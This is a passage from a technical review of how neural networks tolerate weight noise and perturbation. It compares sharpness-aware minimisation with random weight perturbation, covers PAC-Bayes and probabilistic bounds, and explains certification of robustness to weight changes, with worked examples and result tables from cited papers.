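The sampling algorithm heads for −0.434, although −0.161 has the lower worst-case loss.

The gap is much wider for a realistic number of weights. Ang and colleagues used 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits in their experiments, so a linear classifier has 784 weights, excluding any constant term. The component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction, such as the gradient, has a root-mean-square size of 1/√784 = 1/28. To first order, a random disturbance therefore changes the loss by about 1/28 of the steepest possible rise, and half of all draws lower it. The best of 10,000 draws would typically reach about 14% of the steepest rise, and fewer than one draw in 10⁴⁸ would reach half of it.

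With a radius of 1, the "worst-case" simulation therefore in effect trains for the average loss under noise with a variance of 1/784 in each weight, compared with 1 in the expectation-based simulation. Ang and colleagues report better accuracy and lower loss than conventional federated training, but they do not measure the largest loss over the ball. Replacing the random draw with SAM's ascent step would bring the algorithm closer to its stated aim, but would require one extra gradient computation per step.

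The stated convergence rate is also wrong. Ang and colleagues bound the remaining error by a constant times the step size, which is 1/t^α at step t, with α between 0.5 and 1. This bound shrinks more slowly than the 1/t error of ordinary centralised training, yet they conclude that their method eventually converges faster. With α = 0.75 and t = 10,000, 1/t^α is 0.001, while 1/t is 0.0001. In the proof, they treat the superscript t in the step size γᵗ as a power rather than an index, and so sum the step sizes as a geometric series. The mistake is in both versions.

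For non-convex losses, the accepted manuscript suggests splitting the loss into a convex and a non-convex part and replacing the non-convex part with a linear approximation, as Yang and colleagues do. The problem at each step would then be convex, but the algorithm would still minimise an average.

### Three kinds of sharpness

Sharpness is the rise in loss between w and a disturbed point nearby. Wen and colleagues distinguish three versions, each with a disturbance of size rho:

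- **Worst-direction sharpness** is the largest rise anywhere in the ball.
- **Ascent-direction sharpness** is the rise after one step along the gradient.
- **Average-direction sharpness** is the average rise over random directions, which is what the sampling algorithm of Ang and colleagues minimises together with the nominal loss.

If several minima have the same nominal loss and rho is small, worst-direction sharpness favours the one with the smallest top eigenvalue, and average-direction sharpness the one with the smallest trace. Ascent-direction sharpness favours the minimum whose smallest non-zero eigenvalue is lowest. The three can disagree completely, as in this example with two parameters and rho = 0.1:

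| Eigenvalues at the minimum | Worst-direction | Ascent-direction | Average-direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 0.050 | **0.005** | 0.0275 |
| 7 and 7 | **0.035** | 0.035 | 0.0350 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.040 | 0.010 | **0.0250** |

The gradient is zero exactly at a minimum, so the ascent direction is undefined there and the table gives the lowest value in the immediate neighbourhood instead. Parameters close to the minimum can be displaced from it along the direction with the smallest nonzero curvature. The ascent step then follows that direction and misses the steep one, as it did at (0, 0.1).

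Wen and colleagues prove that SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue when it uses all the examples at every step and both rho and the step size are small, even though the argument above suggests that it should prefer the wrong minima. SAM's two approximations together restore the original aim, although each is misleading on its own. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth connected surface and that the largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the rest.

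For example, on the quadratic loss with curvatures 10 and 1, with rho = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, SAM ends up jumping between w₁ = 0.033 and w₁ = −0.033 instead of settling at the minimum, while w₂ shrinks to zero. At w₁ = 0.033, the ascent step leads to 0.133, where the gradient is 1.33, so the update subtracts 0.067 and lands at −0.033. Once w₂ is near zero, the gradient points along the steepest direction, so the ascent step finds almost the worst perturbation.

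If the curvature also depends on another parameter u, the loss is ½c(u)w₁². SAM computes its gradient roughly rho from the valley floor, where the slope with respect to u is about ½rho² times the slope of c. As a result, u drifts slowly towards lower curvature, on a time scale of 1/(step size × rho²), or 2,000 steps with these values.

Wen and colleagues find that SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian instead when each step uses one example. They assume that the network has a single output and fits every example exactly. Each example's Hessian then has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. SAM reduces this eigenvalue for one random example at a time, and the average of these traces over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian. Although SAM is derived from the worst-case model, in this setting it favors a low trace, as the expectation-based model does.

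The leading term in the rise is ½rho² times the trace. This matches the effect of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation rho in every weight, not noise with total length rho. With 784 weights and rho = 0.05, this Gaussian noise has a typical length of 1.4.

The batch size also changes what the perturbation represents. If SAM computes a new ascent direction for each example, it models noise that adapts to the example, whereas a memory chip with a fixed programming error processes every example with the same delta. Choosing the worst delta separately for each example gives an average loss at least as high as choosing the worst shared delta, and usually higher, so training on small batches prepares the network for a stronger adversary than a fixed error.

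Most practical training uses batches of intermediate size, which the theory of Wen and colleagues does not cover. If two examples have different steepest directions, their gradients cannot both align with those directions at any point away from the minimum, so the argument for single examples no longer holds.

### From the expected loss to SAM

Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with an upper bound on the loss on unseen data, which includes the largest training loss over a ball. Their proof first bounds the average loss under Gaussian noise in the parameters. Because the noise vector almost always falls inside a suitable ball, the proof then replaces the average with the maximum over that ball. Wen and colleagues point out that the bound is tighter before this replacement, so the theory supports minimising the average rather than the maximum.

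Möllenhoff and Khan (2023) give a more direct link in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*. According to *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, they show that an optimal relaxation of the objective with random perturbations recovers SAM. A relaxation replaces a quantity with a bound that is easier to work with.

A simpler inequality shows how a maximum can come out of an average. Suppose each of d weights receives independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². For any k of at least 0,

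E[L(w + delta)] ≤ max[L(w + delta) − ½k|delta|²] + ½kσ²d,

where the maximum is over all delta. The average of ½k|delta|² is ½kσ²d, so subtracting the penalty inside and adding its average outside leaves the expected loss unchanged. The inequality then holds because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

Choosing the k that minimises the right-hand side gives the tightest bound of this form. For a quadratic loss at its minimum, the best k is the largest eigenvalue, and the bound on the rise in loss is ½σ²d times that eigenvalue. This equals the worst-case rise over a ball of radius σ√d, the typical length of the noise. Minimising the worst-case loss over such a ball therefore also lowers an upper bound on the average loss.

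That bound may be very loose. With two weights, σ = 0.1, and eigenvalues of 10 and 1, the average rise is 0.055 and the bound is 0.1. With 784 weights, the same σ, one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest at 0.1, the average rise is 0.44 and the bound is 39.2. A designer who cares only about the average would then be guarding against noise that lies entirely in one direction, which practically never happens by chance.

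### When the radius is too large

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on the average loss on unseen data under hardware noise. The bound is the average training loss under stronger noise, plus a term that grows with the ratio of the weights' squared length to the variance of the training noise. Stronger training noise raises the training loss but shrinks the other term, so the bound can be lowest when the training noise exceeds the noise expected from the hardware.

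The proof applies to small random perturbations. Reducing the right-hand side of the bound does not guarantee a lower loss, though the paper's experiments agree with the prediction. The paper notes that a useful bound based on ascent-direction sharpness is harder to derive, and that earlier attempts have not explained SAM's performance.

In the same experiments, SAM gave better results than random perturbation when the hardware noise was small but did poorly when the noise was large. The paper attributes this to vanishing gradients. For example, the loss w²/(1 + w²) is steep near w = 1 but almost flat farther out. At w = 1 the gradient is 0.5. With rho = 0.1, SAM uses the gradient at 1.1, which is 0.45. With rho = 3, it uses the gradient at 4, which is 0.028, so training almost stops.

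The worst-case loss is nearly flat at w = 1. A better search for the worst perturbation would not help, because delta = 3 is already the worst one in the ball. Random perturbation has less of this problem because some draws still land where the loss is steep. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* addresses the problem by starting with a small perturbation and gradually increasing it during training, which improved the convergence of both methods.

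## What each noise model can and cannot guarantee

RWP and SAM reduce the loss under parameter noise, but neither provides an upper bound on it. A guarantee must state the bound, the perturbations it covers, and the data it applies to. A low average loss supports claims about most noise draws, while a certificate covers every perturbation in a set. Both usually apply only to the examples used to calculate them, and extending them to unseen examples requires a further argument.

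### From an average to a share of draws

Let p be the share of noise draws in which the loss is at least t. These draws contribute at least pt to the average. If the loss is never negative, the other draws can't bring the average back down, so

p ≤ E[L(w + delta)]/t.

Markov's inequality uses the average loss to limit how often a high loss can occur. If a nonnegative loss averages 0.1 over the noise draws, it is 1 or more in at most 10% of them. The average alone can't give a better limit, because a loss of 1 in 10% of draws and 0 in the rest also averages 0.1.

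For programming error in analog memory, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 10% of chips have a loss ten or more times the average, provided the loss is never negative. The inequality holds for any kind of noise, but it needs the true average, and a simulation's estimate can be too low. If 1% of draws have a very high loss, a simulation with 100 independent draws misses all of them 37% of the time.

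The inequality also lets us bound the error rate using the average loss. A network that misclassifies an example gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy for that example is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If cross-entropy averages 0.1 over training examples and noise draws, the network misclassifies at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the combinations of example and draw. We can't yet apply this bound to unseen examples.

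Applying the same argument to the squared loss gives p ≤ E[L²]/t². If the loss has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, its average square is 0.02, so it reaches 1 in at most 2% of draws. This is a practical reason to use the squared loss, as Ang and colleagues do.

Shifting the quantity before squaring gives a slightly better limit. Suppose X has mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive s, X can reach k only if (X + s)² reaches (k + s)², which has probability at most (1 + s²)/(k + s)². The best choice, s = 1/k, gives 1/(1 + k²), the formula that Bertsimas and colleagues report. In the example, a loss of 1 is nine standard deviations above the mean, so its probability is at most 1/82, or 1.2%.

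Setting 1/(1 + k²) to 5% gives the earlier limit of 4.36 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.645 for a Gaussian. A distribution reaches this limit exactly if X is 4.36 standard deviations above the mean in 5% of draws and 0.23 below it in the rest.

If a quantity is linear in the noise, its mean and variance follow directly from the mean and covariance of the noise. For example, a linear model with input (2, 1) and independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each weight has an output standard deviation of 0.1 × √5, or 0.224. If the noise is Gaussian, the output rises by at most 0.37 in 95% of draws. A designer who knows only the mean and covariance of the noise has to allow for a rise of 0.97 to cover the same 95%.

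*Incorruptible Neural Networks* defends the Gaussian assumption with the central limit theorem. Because each layer adds up many weighted inputs, the total error is close to Gaussian even if the individual errors are not. This holds only when there are many nearly independent errors of similar size. Even then, the loss is not necessarily Gaussian, because it is a non-linear function of these sums.

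### What a finite test supports

Suppose a designer makes 300 independent noise draws and the loss stays below a chosen limit in all of them. If the true failure rate were 1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The test therefore supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. A single failure among the 300 draws would raise this upper bound to about 1.6%.

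If a network has no failures in n random noise draws, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n when n is large. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws with no failures. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* averages its results over ten noise draws for each trained network. Ten draws can give a reasonable estimate of a mean, but ten successes would only show that the failure rate is below 26%, at the same confidence level.

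The highest loss in a test can serve as the limit. If the test uses 300 draws, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of further draws will exceed that loss. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies similar reasoning to input perturbations. The method samples points from the perturbation set, records the lowest and highest value entering each unit, and chooses the sample size so that the recorded range holds for a stated fraction of the set at a stated confidence. For one unit, it takes 473 samples for both ends of the range to hold for 99% of the set with 95% confidence.

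These calculations assume that the simulated noise matches the noise in use and that the designer chose the network before the test. If a designer tests 20 networks, each with a failure rate of 1%, using 300 fresh draws per network, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes without a failure. Measuring one chip 300 times gives only one draw of its programming error, because that error is the same every time.

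A test on one fixed set of examples supports a claim about noise on those examples only. If each trial combines a new noise draw with a new example not used in training, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the misclassification rate for new chips on new examples.

### A bound for unseen data

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the average loss on unseen data using only the training data. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* takes its version from earlier work, including that of Foret and colleagues. The noise is independent and Gaussian, with variance σ² in each of d weights. With probability at least 1 − q over the choice of n training examples,

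average unseen loss ≤ average training loss + √(K/(n − 1)),

where both averages include the noise and

K = ¼d log(1 + |w|²/(dσ²)) + ¼ + log(n/q) + 2 log(6n + 3d).

In its standard form, the underlying theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate.

The first term of K measures how far training has moved the weights. The proof uses a reference distribution, a Gaussian centred on zero, that is fixed before any data are seen. After training, the noisy weights follow a Gaussian centred on w. The more these two distributions differ, the more w may reflect accidents of the training sample. The usual measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is ½d log(1 + |w|²/(dσ²)) when the reference Gaussian has the width that minimises it. That width depends on w, which isn't known in advance, so the width has to be chosen from a list fixed before training. The smaller terms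 of K include a correction for this choice.

More noise makes the two distributions overlap more and so reduces K. For a linear classifier with 784 weights, 60,000 training examples and a root-mean-square weight of ten times σ, the bound with q = 0.05 adds 0.125 to the average training loss. Doubling σ while keeping the weights the same reduces this term to 0.106.

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* relies on this effect in its earlier argument for training with stronger noise than the hardware produces. The argument assumes that both noise levels are small and that the Hessian of the unseen-data loss has a positive trace. By the trace formula, the average unseen loss then rises with the noise variance, so an upper bound on that loss under the stronger training noise also holds under the weaker noise in use. In the example, doubling the training noise improves the bound if it raises the average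 training loss by less than 0.019.

A designer can't check the assumption about the trace from the training data alone. The paper argues that most curvatures should be positive once training has converged. It also plots the test error of networks trained at three noise levels, and the error rises with the noise over the whole range tested.

When the noise is large, a positive Hessian trace does not guarantee that an upper bound on the average loss also holds for weaker noise. For example, the loss 2 + cos(w) − ½cos(3w) has a second derivative of 3.5 at w = 0. The average loss there is 2.50 without noise, 2.72 at σ = 0.5 and 2.32 at σ = 1.5, so an upper bound of 2.4 proved for σ = 1.5 would fail at σ = 0.5.

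The paper's appendix restates Theorem 4.1 incorrectly. In the main text, the right-hand side of the theorem contains the average training loss under training noise. The restatement, Theorem A.2, replaces this with the average unseen loss under the noise in use, which is also the quantity on the left. The printed inequality is therefore trivial, since it bounds a quantity by itself plus something positive. The proof that follows supports the version in the main text.

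The bound gives no useful guarantee of accuracy for large networks. The ResNet-18 in the paper's experiments has about 11 million weights and is trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100. If the weights are ten times as large as the noise, the bound adds about 16 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1. The experiments also scale the noise to the largest weight in each filter, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed variance. The bound may still explain why stronger training noise helps.

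If a network is small enough to give a useful bound on the average error rate, Markov's inequality also limits the fraction of chips with high error rates. For example, if the error rate on unseen data, averaged over chips, is at most 5%, then at most a quarter of chips have an error rate of 20% or more.

### How a certificate works

A certificate needs an upper limit on the loss over the whole uncertainty set, which a search such as SAM's ascent step can't supply.

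Interval bound propagation gets an upper limit by replacing each number in the network with a range. Suppose a weight of 1 may change by up to 0.1 in either direction and its input is 1, so their product h lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Two ReLU units then compute 2h and h, and the output is their difference. The method gives 2h a range of 1.8 to 2.2 and h a range of 0.9 to 1.1, so it gives the difference a range of 0.7 to 1.3.

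This range is sound, meaning that it contains every possible output, but it is three times too wide because the true output is h. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same h. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) shows that intervals are much too wide even in networks with linear activations. The paper studies disturbed inputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

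Linear bounds avoid much of this loss by keeping each value as a formula. In the example, both ReLU inputs are always positive, so the output is 2h − h = h and the range is exact. If a ReLU's input y can have either sign, two parallel lines enclose the function. For y between −1 and 3, the ReLU lies between 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Replacing the bent function with straight lines leaves a gap of 0.75 between the bounds, and such gaps accumulate from layer to layer.

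In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use linear bounds to certify a classifier when the weights of one layer change. They bound each class's score from below and above by linear functions of the disturbed weights. These functions are easy to minimise or maximise over a box, in which each weight can change by at most a fixed radius. If the minimum of the correct class's lower bound is above the maximum of every other class's upper bound, no disturbance in the box can change the prediction. A binary search then finds the largest radius that passes this test. A failed test does not prove that a harmful disturbance exists, because the bounds may be too loose.

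When two layers change at once, disturbed weights multiply disturbed inputs, so Weng and colleagues switch to intervals from the second disturbed layer onwards. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extend linear bounds to networks in which every weight is an interval. The sign of a weight determines whether the upper or the lower line applies to the unit it multiplies. If a weight could lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, its sign is unknown and neither line is guaranteed to hold, so the method uses constant limits for that unit. The same applies to every weight whose magnitude is smaller than the radius of its interval.

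In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derive a simpler formula for the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the values entering the last layer are (3, 1, 0, 2) and each weight in that layer can change by up to rho. Each score can then change by up to 6 rho, so the margin can fall by up to 12 rho. If the margin is 1.2, the predicted class can't change for any rho below 0.1.

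If the disturbed layer is three layers before the final one, the change can grow on its way to the output. If the same values enter the disturbed layer, each of its units changes by up to 6 rho. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 5 in both of the layers between, the change can grow to 150 rho. If the absolute differences between the two classes' weights in the final layer add up to 4, the margin can fall by 600 rho, and the certified radius is only 0.002.

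Both methods have a printed formula that needs correcting before use. In Weng and colleagues' formula for a second disturbed layer, the lower limit has a plus sign that should be a minus. With a weight of 1, an input of exactly 1 and a radius of 0.1, it gives 1.1 instead of 0.9. For disturbances in all layers, Tsai and colleagues use the largest column sum of each weight matrix, but the correct term in the proof is the largest row sum. For a unit that sums ten inputs, each with a weight of 1, this understates the change by a factor of ten.

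An exact calculation would remove the looseness, but *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether every allowed weight fault is safe is complete for the universal theory of the reals. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a general statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, and no efficient method is known for that. The paper also notes that a convolutional layer stores a weight once and uses it in many places, so a single fault corrupts every use. A method that gives each use its own interval is still sound, but its bounds are looser.

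*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that exact verification of ReLU networks stays hard even when their parameters are randomly changed.

### How large the certified disturbances are

Weng and colleagues certified the last four layers of a ten-layer, fully connected network, one layer at a time. They compared the radii with the largest weight change made by an attack that misclassifies chosen images and leaves the rest alone:

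| Disturbed layer | Certified, MNIST digits | Attack, MNIST digits | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.150 |

For the digits, the certified radius falls by a factor of about 4,000 from layer 10 to layer 7, while the size of the attack falls by less than half, so most of the decline probably comes from loose bounds rather than fragile layers. The attack does not give the true limit either, because it must also preserve the other predictions and so may be larger than necessary.

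On the digits, the certificate for layer 10 covers rounding to the nearest 0.01, which changes each parameter by at most 0.005, but the certificate for layer 9 does not. Rounding also changes all layers at once, and no single-layer certificate covers that.

Certified radii can still be useful as design rules. Weng and colleagues used the radii from 100 training images to limit how far rounding could move each weight, and the test accuracy of an eight-layer network improved by around 10%. They usually set the limit at the median radius, which is too large to certify half of those images, so the improvement is an experimental result, not a guarantee.

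Tsai and colleagues added their limit on how far the margin can fall to the training loss. They trained a four-layer network with 128, 64, 32 and 10 units on the digits, using a radius of 0.01 for every weight. This radius is large for such a formula. If an image's pixel values add up to 100, it allows every unit in the first layer to change by 1. The best combination of penalties roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. This result shows resistance to one strong search, an attack of 200 gradient steps, but a better search might find worse disturbances.

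*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) considers a ball that covers all the weights together. If a disturbance changes the scores by at most Λ times its length, it must be at least margin/(√2 Λ) long to change the prediction. In the last-layer example, Λ is the length of (3, 1, 0, 2), or 3.74, so the radius is 1.2/(1.414 × 3.74) = 0.23.

For one image and a ResNet-18 network, the reported margin is 2.55 and the reported Λ is about 564, which gives a radius of 0.0032. Spread evenly over the network's 11 million weights, a disturbance of that size changes each weight by about one millionth. Setting small weights to zero changed the prediction only when the total disturbance reached 0.091, almost 30 times the radius.

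This radius is an estimate and not a full certificate, because Evans and Tanner compute Λ from the slopes at the trained weights, and the slopes may be steeper elsewhere in the ball. For example, the margin 3 − w² equals 2 at w = 1, where its slope is −2. Dividing the margin by the size of the slope suggests that w can safely move by 1, but the margin reaches zero when w increases by only 0.73.

Evans and Tanner also tested how far the weight matrices of Phi-2, a language model, could be compressed by reducing their rank (the number of independent rows) from 2,560. Using the slope-based bound, they estimated that predictions on the samples would stay the same down to a rank of about 2,100. A more direct local approximation lowered the estimate to about 1,900, but they describe that approximation as a tool for studying sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

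In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025) look for the largest connected region of parameters in which every point provably meets a requirement, rather than testing a given set. If an update takes the parameters outside this region, they move them back into it, so that later training doesn't spoil what the network has learned. A designer could use such a region to decide how accurately a chip has to store each weight.

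### Certificates and unseen data

Most of these certificates apply to one example at a time. A designer can estimate how often new examples would pass by certifying images not used in training. If 900 of 1,000 such images pass at a radius fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the pass rate on new images from the same source is at least 86%.

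For some small networks, a certificate can limit how much parameter noise changes the output on any possible input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* proves such a limit for the network it constructs, whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output changes by at most a weighted sum of the absolute parameter changes, with a factor of 2 for hidden weights and 1 for the output bias. If only ten hidden weights are off, each by 0.001, the output changes by at most 0.02 on any input.

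Tsai and colleagues bound the share of unseen examples for which some disturbance of one layer causes an error. Their bound is the share of training examples whose margin is too small after subtracting the worst-case change, plus terms that grow with the size of the weight matrices and shrink with the number of training examples. One of their experiments used 1,000 training images, for which the last of these terms alone adds 0.13 at 95% confidence. A bound on an error rate is informative only if it is below 1, but they call theirs non-vacuous because it decreases as the training set grows.

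*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses certificates to bound the gap between training loss and loss on unseen data. The disturbances here come from the data, not the hardware. *Abstract Gradient Training* gives a box that contains every parameter vector that training could produce if someone replaced one training example. The largest change in loss over this box shows how much the network depends on any single example.

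The expected gap is an average over all the training sets that might have occurred, so a certificate for one training set is not enough to bound it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore discount each possible training set's such change by a factor of exp(−β) for every example that differs from the observed set, and take the largest result. At 95% confidence and with β = 1/√n, the bound on the expected gap is about 3.9 times this maximum, so a maximum of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.039.

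The method makes no assumption about the shape of the loss, but it needs a bounded box, which the software checks. The largest experiments fine-tune classification heads, the small final parts that turn a language model's internal values into class scores. In these experiments, the certificate covers changes to the head but not to the language model beneath it.

### Converting a radius into a probability

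As in the ball method of Wang and colleagues, the share of noise draws inside a certified ball is a lower limit on the share in which the network succeeds. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, the share inside the ball depends strongly on the radius. For 100 weights with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the coverage is:

| Certified radius | Share of noise draws covered |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2% |
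| 0.9 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 52% |
| 1.115 | 95% |
| 1.2 | 99.7% |

A radius of 1 equals σ√d, the typical length of the noise, but only about half of the draws fall within it. A radius 11.5% larger contains 95% of them.

Noise stays inside a box only if every weight stays within its own limit. To contain the noise with 95% probability, the box needs a half-width of 3.47σ for 100 weights and 4.56σ for 10,000. If layer 10 in the experiment by Weng and colleagues had 10,000 weights, its certified radius of 0.0083 on the digits would allow noise with a standard deviation of 0.0018. With the same number of weights, layer 7's radius of 0.000002 would allow only 0.0000004.

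A certificate that limits the loss within a set of perturbations can also limit the average loss, provided the loss has an upper limit outside the set. For example, if the loss is at most 0.1 in a set that contains 95% of the noise draws, and at most 1 elsewhere, the average is at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the certificate alone does not bound its average.

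A low average rise in loss does not by itself limit the worst-case rise. If a quadratic loss curves in only one of d directions, the worst rise over a ball of radius σ√d is d times the average rise under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per weight. With 10,000 weights, an average rise of 0.01 would then mean a worst-case rise of 100.

For other losses, the ratio has no upper limit. Take 100 weights with σ = 0.1, and suppose the loss is zero except within 0.1 of one point at distance 1 from w. A noise draw lands in that region with probability below 10⁻⁷⁹. Even a loss of 10⁷⁰ there would add less than 10⁻⁹ to the average, and no realistic number of random tests would find it. A proven limit on the slope of the loss would rule out such a spike, but a low average does not imply such a limit.

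## When average and worst-case training choose different networks

Minimising the average loss and minimising the largest loss can produce the same network. They always do when the loss is a convex quadratic, the noise has mean zero, and the uncertainty set is symmetric (it contains −delta whenever it contains delta).

### When the two models agree

Write the loss as

L(w) = L₀ + ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀),

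where w₀ is a minimiser, L₀ is the loss there, and H has no negative eigenvalues. The trace formula is exact for a quadratic loss, so the expected loss is L(w) + ½tr(CH), where C is the covariance of the noise. The added term is the same at every w, so w₀ also minimises the expected loss.

For the worst case, take any delta in the set and average its effect with that of −delta. The first-order terms cancel:

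½L(w + delta) + ½L(w − delta) = L(w) + ½deltaᵀH delta.

Because L(w) is at least L₀, the right-hand side is at least L₀ + ½deltaᵀH delta, which is L(w₀ + delta). The larger of the two losses on the left is at least their average. So either delta or −delta produces at least as much loss at w as delta does at w₀. The worst-case loss at w therefore can't be lower than at w₀.

Some quadratic losses, such as the squared error in linear regression with more weights than examples, have many minimisers. These minimisers are all equally good under both models, because a given perturbation delta raises the loss by the same amount at each.

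Average-case and worst-case training can give different weights if the noise has a nonzero mean and the set of possible perturbations is asymmetric about zero. Let L(w) = w², and let the perturbation delta, which is added to w, be 1 in 20% of draws and 0 in the rest. The expected loss is lowest at w = −0.2, where it is 0.16 and the worst-case loss is 0.64. The worst-case loss is lowest at w = −0.5, where the expected and worst-case losses are both 0.25.

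The two noise models can also rank networks differently if the noise depends on the weights. In the earlier linear model with input (2, 1) and target 4, the weights (1.6, 0.8) and (1, 2) both fit exactly. If each weight can be off by up to 10%, the output can shift by up to 0.4 in either case, so the worst-case loss is the same for both. Under independent proportional noise of variance σ², the average loss is 10.88σ² for the first pair and 8σ² for the second, so the second is better under the average-case model.

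### Two minima with different curvature

When the noise is additive with mean zero and the worst-case perturbation set is symmetric, average and worst-case training can choose different networks only if curvature differs between solutions. Suppose a network with 100 weights has two minima, A and B, both with a nominal loss of 0.1. The Hessian at A has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero, while at B all 100 eigenvalues are 2. Assume that the loss is quadratic around each minimum over the full range of the noise.

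Let the noise be Gaussian with σ = 0.1 in each weight, and let the uncertainty set be a ball of radius 1. That radius is σ√100, the typical length of the noise, so the two models describe disturbances of similar size. The average rise is ½σ² times the trace, and the largest rise is ½rho² times the top eigenvalue:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 100 | 200 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 2 |
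| Average loss | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.1 + 50 = 50.1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |

The expectation-based model chooses A and the worst-case model chooses B. Under random noise, the loss at A is 0.1 + 0.5z², where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The loss exceeds 2 in about 5% of draws, but it reaches 50.1 only when |z| is at least 10, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. An adversary who can move the weights by a distance of 1 would reach 50.1 every time. At B the loss does not depend on the direction of the disturbance, and most draws give a loss between 0.8 and 1.4.

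The amount of noise doesn't affect either ranking here, because the nominal losses are equal. If they differ, the ranking can change with the noise even under the expectation-based model. Suppose C has a nominal loss of 0.1 and a trace of 200, while D has a nominal loss of 0.3 and a trace of 100. Their average losses are 0.1 + 100σ² and 0.3 + 50σ², so C is better when σ is below about 0.063 and D is better above that. If one method wins an experiment at low noise and another wins at high noise, the reversal may therefore be due to differences in nominal loss and average curvature, and not to worst-case behavior.

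### SAM and RWP under random noise

*Incorruptible Neural Networks* compares RWP, which adds random noise to the weights during training, with SAM, which shifts them one step in the direction that increases the loss. The main experiments train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Each score is an average over ten noise draws and three trained networks.

The test noise is Gaussian, and its strength is a fraction of the largest weight in each filter, so 0.02 means a standard deviation of 2% of that weight. (The printed formula scales the variance by the largest weight, not the standard deviation. Enlarging a filter's weights would then reduce the relative noise, which the paper says is impossible.)

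The table gives the best accuracy for each method at each noise level, with the training setting in brackets:

| Test noise | Ordinary training | Best RWP (training noise) | Best SAM (rho) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% | 78.96% (0.03) | 81.15% (0.2) |
| 0.02 | 77.24% | 77.65% (0.05) | 79.12% (0.3) |
| 0.03 | 71.95% | 76.26% (0.05) | 76.82% (0.3) |
| 0.05 | 56.21% | 71.04% (0.06) | 66.51% (0.3) |
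| 0.07 | 47.09% | 61.36% (0.08) | 53.61% (0.2) |

SAM leads by 1.5 points at 0.02 and trails by almost 8 at 0.07. Its 0.6-point lead at 0.03 is too small to be reliable, since SAM's scores there vary by about a point between noise draws and by another point between trained networks. The same reversal occurs in all seven residual networks in the comparison, which differ in depth and width. SAM leads by 1.4 to 2.3 points at 0.02 and trails by 5.1 to 11.5 points at 0.07.

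SAM's lead at a noise level of 0.02 came mostly from its higher accuracy without noise. The SAM network with rho = 0.3 scored 80.27% without noise and lost 1.15 points at 0.02, while the RWP network with training noise of 0.05 started at 78.69% and lost 1.04 points. At 0.07, the best SAM network fell by 27.5 points and the best RWP network by 15.7, a difference that more than made up for RWP's lower starting accuracy. These results resemble the example of C and D, with SAM's network as C and RWP's as D.

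Training with RWP noise of 0.08 made the network more tolerant of noise but reduced its noise-free accuracy from 79.31% to 77.05%. A moderate SAM radius raised noise-free accuracy, so these results give a designer who expects very little noise no reason to choose RWP.

All these scores are averages over random noise, so they don't measure how well each method protects against the worst case, even though SAM trains against an approximately worst-case disturbance. Minimum B would also lose to A in a test with random noise, although B is far safer against an adversary.

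### Training with more noise than the network will meet

In these experiments, when the aim was a low average loss under noise, training with stronger noise than the test level did at least as well as training at the test level. The gain was 0.01 points at a test noise of 0.02, 0.4 at 0.03, 0.6 at 0.05 and 2.0 at 0.07. The strongest constant training noise in the comparison was 0.08, so a higher level might have done better at 0.07.

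The paper predicted this from its PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the loss on unseen data. Results on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image set, support the explanation that the extra noise helps on new images and not on the training images. With test noise of 0.02, the two training levels gave:

| Training noise | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
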